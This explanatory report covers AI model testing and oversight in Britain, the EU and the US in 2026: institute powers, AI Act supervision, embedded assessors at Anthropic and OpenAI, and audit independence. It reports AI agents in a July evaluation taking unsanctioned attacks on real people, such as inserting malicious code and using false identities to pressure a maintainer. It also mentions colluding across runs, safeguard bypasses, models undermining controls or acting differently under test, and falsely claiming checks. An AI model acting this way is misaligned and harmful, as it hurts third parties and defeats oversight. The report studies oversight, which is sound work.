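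In the House of Lords that June, a peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch, including weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer complained that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. Anthropic did not necessarily ignore the findings, since it may have repaired some of the weaknesses first, but the decision to release the models was its own.

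The Pentagon's operational test office can at least stop a trial from starting and delay full production. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stressed that the British institute "is not a regulator". The MPs counted ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and halt their deployment.

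The government had already proposed to fill part of the first gap. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that the government added in October to its proposals for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Enforcing this against a company with no British office would be difficult, especially if the company's own government had told it to refuse.

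### Who judges the products in Britain

Under regulation at the point of use, the buyers of AI and the regulators of each field judge whether it is fit for use. The medicines regulator oversees software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans. The Ministry of Defence has to decide whether a targeting aid works well enough for its forces. A local council choosing software to draft letters can run its own trial.

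The institute's findings can reach some of these bodies more easily than others. The partners Kyle named in 2025 included the defence ministry's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Home Office. All of them deal with security or crime, so a discovery about cyberattacks should reach the defence ministry fairly easily. He named no regulator of medicines or employment, and the institute has no statute of its own that would require it to send its results to such a regulator.

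The institute's conclusions do reach the top of government. In late November Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute had written that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this remained highly uncertain. But in September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) had complained to the institute's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

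Buyers mostly have to rely on what the institute publishes. The business magazine Raconteur reported that, at an earlier point, the institute had evaluated 22 models without naming them and had published only two detailed evaluations. A hospital could learn that every model had weaknesses, but not how its own supplier's model compared with another. The institute has since published more results under the models' names. In September 2026, for example, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This would help a hospital decide how much access to give a product based on Astra, but it would not show whether the product summarises patients' notes correctly.

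The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, found the AI Security Institute technically excellent but disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel companies to provide models, set conditions for release and intervene after harm.

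In the Commons in May 2026, Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, said the institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. The minister had just pointed to existing rules at the point of use and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, according to Westminster Brief. Such powers can punish or stop a harmful service, but someone has to apply them quickly. Even if the institute had found the weakness before release, it could only have asked xAI to fix it.

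Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a modest connection between the two jobs. The institute could help define how firms should test AI for critical public services, and Britain's accreditation service could certify firms that meet the standard. Buyers would then benefit from the institute's expertise without its staff having to test every product. They acknowledge that this would widen the institute's remit and need a political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff and do not think it should lead the adoption of AI in public services.

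### What risk evaluators need from a test facility

Testing a model's cyberattack skills with its safeguards switched off can itself be dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case in which the institute's precautions were inadequate.

In July 2026 the institute gave seven models tasks on two practice networks, in 122 runs. It disabled the developers' filters against misuse and left the internet open, partly so that the AI agents could download tools. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

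The institute had given the agents access to the internet, so they did not have to break out of a sealed environment. Its virtual machines protected its internal systems but not other people on the internet. Staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and no monitoring designed for the evaluation was running while the agents worked.

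The institute is now adding detailed controls on which parts of the internet its practice networks can reach, as it already had in its other evaluations. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It will also check that tasks are solvable, because faulty instructions had led agents in some runs to conclude that they could succeed only by going beyond the task. Restricting internet access involves a trade-off, since a model without it may appear less capable than it would be if a criminal used it.

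The runs were not properly isolated from each other either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. This weakens the results as well as the security, because 122 runs that can help each other provide less evidence than 122 independent attempts.

Some outside evaluators work inside AI companies and can use the companies' systems, but a public institute that tests models itself has to pay for this kind of containment. That is a good reason to keep the most dangerous tests off the computers used for ordinary product trials, but a weaker reason to put the two groups of testers under different heads, because one organisation can run both a secure laboratory and an ordinary office.

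### How the AI Act divides supervision

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, which can perform many kinds of task, from an AI system, which is a product that people use. Companies that make general-purpose models must document them. Those with the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

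Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these duties, and it does so through its AI Office. Under Article 92, the office may evaluate a model if the company's documents don't provide enough information to judge whether the company has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can require access to the model through a programming interface or other means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

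The Commission may then tell the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. A company that refuses access or disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British institute lacks these powers. But even in the EU, a company can release a model without the office's approval.

Other organisations deal with high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, education and access to essential services. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and security. The type of system determines who carries out the assessment.

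| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring tool | The provider itself |
| Biometric system, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the EU's technical standards. Otherwise, a notified body |
| AI in a medical device | A notified body, if the law on medical devices requires one |

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments. Article 31 requires it to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, selling or using high-risk AI systems, and it may not offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. However, the provider usually chooses which notified body to hire and could take its next system to a more lenient one, whereas a Pentagon programme manager cannot choose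 a different Director for the next weapon.

National market surveillance authorities oversee AI systems already on sale. They can investigate a high-risk system, order its provider to correct it, and remove it from the market.

Almost none of this tests whether a system is worth buying. The Act requires a hiring tool to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but no public body has to check whether the tool chooses better employees than an experienced manager would. The employer has to judge that. A provider's conformity assessment most resembles developmental testing in the military, because the builder checks its product against written requirements. The Act doesn't require anything like the military's independent operational trials before a hiring tool is sold.

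### The dates now in force

The EU postponed much of this in 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments took effect on 27 July. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems had been due to apply six days later.

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that make general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce those duties |
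| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, and a duty on older generative systems to mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

Tech Jacks Solutions reported after the political agreement in May that the AI Office would still begin enforcing the EU's rules on models in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the high-risk rules for employment will apply from December 2027. The EU can therefore enforce its rules on models for 16 months before its high-risk rules apply to hiring tools. During that time, employers must still obey existing laws on discrimination and personal data.

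Article 111 of the Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the new rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by a final deadline. A provider that sells its tool to private employers therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027.

### A hiring tool with a fault nobody owns

Suppose a small firm in Lyon sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool sends each CV to a general-purpose model made by a large American company and converts the answer into a score. It launches in January 2028, so the high-risk rules apply. The firm tests the tool on 5,000 old applications, finds that it shortlists men and women at the same rate, and completes its own conformity assessment.

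In June the American company updates the model. The new version gives less credit to people with career gaps, and the tool now shortlists 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. Each organisation has a reason it might miss the change.

| Organisation | Its responsibility | Why it may miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | The model's documentation and systemic risks | It does not know how the tool turns answers into a shortlist. |
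| Tool firm | The hiring tool as a whole | It may not know that the model has changed, and cannot inspect it. |
| Employer | Human oversight and monitoring during use | It sees too few applicants. |
| AI Office | The rules on models | Unequal shortlists from one tool may not break those rules. |
| National authority | The rules on high-risk tools | It may not investigate until someone complains. |

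The employer's difficulty is partly statistical. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 40 and 30 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it would need roughly 350 applicants of each sex ((1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1²). A company that hires ten people a year may never have that many. The tool firm could find the pattern much sooner by combining results from all its customers, if its contracts allow it.

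The Act makes the tool firm, as the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for keeping it compliant, whoever made the model. But the firm lacks the means to examine the cause, and the American company, which has them, has no duty to check the shortlists. The Act tries to address this by requiring model companies to give documentation to firms that build on their models. It also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Lyon firm could use this agreement to insist on notice before each update, then repeat its test on the 5,000 applications. However, a small customer may find it hard to get such terms from a large supplier.

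If an applicant complains, the national authority may be unable to finish its investigation without information about the model. Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. But the office may have spent months studying whether the model can assist with cyberattacks and have nothing on how the model assesses CVs. The office could ask the company for documents, but it can evaluate a model only if there is a question about the model rules or a systemic risk, and a biased ranking in one product may raise neither.

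An employer that pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot instead of using the specialist tool may itself become the provider under Article 25, because it is putting a general product to a high-risk use. It would then have to complete a conformity assessment, which many employers will not realise. National authorities are supposed to work with the AI Office on general-purpose systems that people can use directly for high-risk tasks, but they first need to learn that an employer is using one for such a task.

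The arrangement changes again if the American company builds the hiring tool itself, because the EU combines supervision of the model and the product when one company makes both. Even before the amendments, the AI Office had the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems whose provider had also made the underlying model. The Commission proposed in 2025 to make the office the only supervisor of most such systems, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the final amendments expanded the office's enforcement role.

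This removes the delay of passing questions between authorities, and the office can ask one company about both the update and the shortlists. It also creates a risk that Congress tried to avoid in 1987 by keeping the Pentagon's Director out of developmental testing. If the office had examined the model earlier and missed how it treats career gaps, a finding against the hiring tool could expose the office's own mistake.

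## Outside assessors inside AI companies, 2026

The European Commission can order a company to open its model to evaluators, but in the United States evaluators still need the company's permission. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI invited outside assessors to work inside their offices, on terms set by the companies. These assessors see records that earlier evaluators rarely saw.

### Anthropic and METR

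In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its finished models and how it trains them. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

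Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting company Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

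Anthropic likened the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fails on one important point, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners but Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had raised the point about METR's authority a month earlier.

On 5 November, METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there for just over eleven weeks, starting in August, or about half a year's work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its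 models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

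In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence of METR's independence, though it has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to use, which would be a harder test.

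### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly promised employee-like access. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* were narrower. They cover METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms.

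| Assessor | What it examines | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models and records |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | At first, one large training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with a handful of models |
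| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team beforehand and decides whether the team may see more than the agreed material. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted and refused. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, by contrast, sends Congress the same report that the Secretary receives.

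Apollo's terms add a restriction on publishing what it learns in interviews. If an engineer tells an assessor that the team skipped a safety check to meet a deadline, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

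EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already judged the terms too weak for a credible embedded evaluation, but went ahead. Its right to describe the limits lets outsiders discount a reassuring report but does not give Apollo the missing records.

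### Money and goodwill

An evaluator that charges a developer no fee can still depend on it. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR has other funding, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce also works without a fee, but OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing and provides equipment and office space.

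Refusing fees removes a plain conflict of interest. An auditor with a $2 million annual contract might have a 90 per cent chance of renewal after a favourable report, but only a 50 per cent chance after an unfavourable one. A critical report would then cost that auditor an expected $800,000 the following year (0.4 × $2 million). An unpaid assessor has no fee to lose, but it may lose its access, which would leave it with much less to offer its donors.

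METR has been unusually open about this pressure. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected its work. It offered companies a "silent exit option" and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor important to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but they all favour the companies.

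Gyges also objects to assessors' personal ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The accountants' rule is a sensible one to follow, but few people can examine an advanced AI model, and many of them know each other. Screening the people assigned to each company for such ties would be easier than finding an organisation with none.

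Political opponents also question evaluators' independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about AI. An evaluator could satisfy every financial rule and still face this complaint. Publishing methods that critics can repeat would answer it better than disclosing more about personal connections, but heavy redaction makes such methods difficult to publish.

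### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: the company's own controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the standards also cover protection against AI systems gaining access they should not have, and that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

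The auditors' subject is therefore the company's safety arrangements. Nothing in this list asks them to find out whether a model drafts accurate letters.

Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, a deadline the White House set on 3 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will hire auditors before the standards for the audits are settled.

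The companies hire the auditors, so they presumably also choose and pay them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the instructions to the companies as "police yourselves". In early December it was still unclear how independent an auditor had to be, whether it could sell the same company other services, what it could demand to see, who would read its report, and what would happen if the report was bad.

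Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. If the White House accepts this, a company can meet the audit requirement with an assessment whose scope it sets and whose staff it approves.

New laws may eventually require more. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) surveys the new legislation. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly independent audit covering catastrophic risk. California will certify "independent verification organisations", expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria, but does not require any company to use one. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. A separate draft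 would give most of the licensing to CAISI.

### Proposals for stronger audits

The most detailed plan for what an audit should cover predates the accord. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed in January that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. A model can do harm inside a company before any customer has used it, and a test of the finished product would miss that harm.

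One proposal grades audits on four levels, by how much confidence their results deserve. The first level matches the best current practice. At the second, the recommended near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. The top two levels are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Stating an audit's level would help readers of METR's and Apollo's reports, who now have to work out from the stated restrictions how much to trust each conclusion.

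Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial relationships and use standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop for a lenient auditor. People who move between auditing and industry would have to wait before working on the same matters. A nonprofit body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The many contributors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, whose organisations would gain work from such a system but also be subject to its rules.

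Kalkar and colleagues deal more fully with payment. They want evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they judge without burdening taxpayers. Their design puts a fund between those who pay and those who evaluate, with rules for collecting the money, selecting qualified evaluators and paying them. In the example above, the auditor would no longer lose $800,000 by writing a critical report, as long as the companies had no say in who got the next assignment.

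The fund would do less for METR or Transluce, which take no fees. The developer could still refuse access, reject a member of the team or narrow the assignment. Removing that pressure would take a law that requires companies to admit a qualified evaluator and gives someone outside the company the power to settle disputes about access.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* why control of access matters. They distinguish design authority (the power to decide what to test and how) from infrastructure authority (control over the computers, data, money and models that the test needs). They ask on what terms evaluators get these resources, whether the resources are good enough for the purpose, and whether evaluators can choose their tests, publish and continue without anyone's approval.

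They applied this framework to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. Evaluators who had design authority but not infrastructure authority never achieved more than partial independence. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and translated test data, but there is no record that it ran a model itself. Twelve projects are a small sample, and lack of money explains some of their difficulties. But METR, which is well funded, is in a similar position at OpenAI. It can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI controls the run, the records and the computers.

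### Helping a developer and auditing it

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the chance and scale of harm from AI. Its open questions include who should build such a risk model and who should validate it. The strictest answer is that no organisation should both help and audit the same developer.

Suppose an outside group helps a company design a monitor that watches AI agents for attempts to steal data. A year later, the company asks the same group whether its monitoring works. If the monitor has missed something, the group has to report its own mistake. The group may also miss the flaw again, because it will probably test for the kinds of theft it considered when designing the monitor. The rules for the Pentagon's Director and the EU's notified bodies guard against the same conflict.

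OpenAI's agreements mix the two roles. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make training safer, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The help may be valuable, but it shouldn't count as an independent audit of the same training run. Apollo's case is less clear. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo had already worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming. An assessor who looks for weaknesses in a method has less reason to defend it than one who designed it, but years of joint research can still make two groups think alike.

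The main objection to a strict ban is that evaluators learn what to look for by working closely with developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, and others depend on the company's procedures. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo sells embedded evaluation, but the British institute's July incident supports the point about procedures, because no test of the model would have shown that monitoring was missing.

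This objection supports giving assessors access more strongly than it supports letting them advise the developer. An assessor can read training records and question engineers without designing their safeguards. A ban on advice should still allow assessors to report faults to the developer at once, which the Osprey's operational testers mostly did not do.

Assessing is harder to separate from advising once the engineers ask how to correct the fault. An assessor who answers in detail has become an adviser on that safeguard, and someone else should judge the repair. Because so few people are qualified, it would make sense to limit the ban to one subject and a fixed period. The group that designed the data-theft monitor could still audit the company's protections against biological misuse, but would have to leave the monitor to others for, say, two years.

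### Independence without separation, and the reverse

None of these rules determines whether the same body should evaluate risk and test fitness for use. The two tests can be combined or separated whether or not the assessor is independent of the developer.

| Arrangement | Independent of the developer? | Separate bodies for the two tests? |
|---|---|---|
| METR studies a model's risks inside Anthropic, and a benefits office runs its own letter trial. | Partly for risk, largely for letters | Yes |
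| One public agency, with its own budget and a legal right of access, runs both tests. | Yes | No |
| The developer hires one firm for the cyberattack evaluation and another for the letter trial. | No | Yes |
| The developer's own staff run both tests. | No | No |

The developer has more control over risk evaluation than over fitness-for-use testing. A benefits office can test the letter-drafting product it has bought with its own files and caseworkers, but it cannot inspect the developer's training records or unreleased models. A rule guaranteeing access to these would therefore help risk evaluators more than putting the caseworkers under different management.

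Separation matters more if commercial firms do the auditing. A consultancy might earn $5 million a year helping public offices choose and install products built on one company's models, and $500,000 auditing those models' risks. Even if a neutral fund paid for the audit, the firm would have a reason to want the next model released, because a finding that kept it off the market would endanger the larger business. The firm would have this conflict despite being financially independent of the developer. A rule against advising the developer would not cover it, because the firm advises the public offices.

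Proposals for outside auditors differ on where to separate risk evaluation from fitness-for-use testing. Brundage and colleagues include harm from errors and unreliable performance among the risks to audit, so their scheme could cover wrong sums in benefit letters. Kalkar and colleagues want verification organisations to examine particular uses as well as models. They note that the same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and that perhaps only the screening would need an outside check. They would tie each finding to a specific version and use, so a favourable result for the screening tool would not apply to the letter-drafting tool.

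Fitness testers will sometimes need the embedded assessors' findings. If Transluce found that a released OpenAI model often claims to have checked figures when it hasn't, and that OpenAI's tests don't detect this, a benefits office using the model would want to know before sending its next batch of letters. Under the present agreement, OpenAI would see the report first and could ask for redactions, and nobody would have a duty to warn the office.
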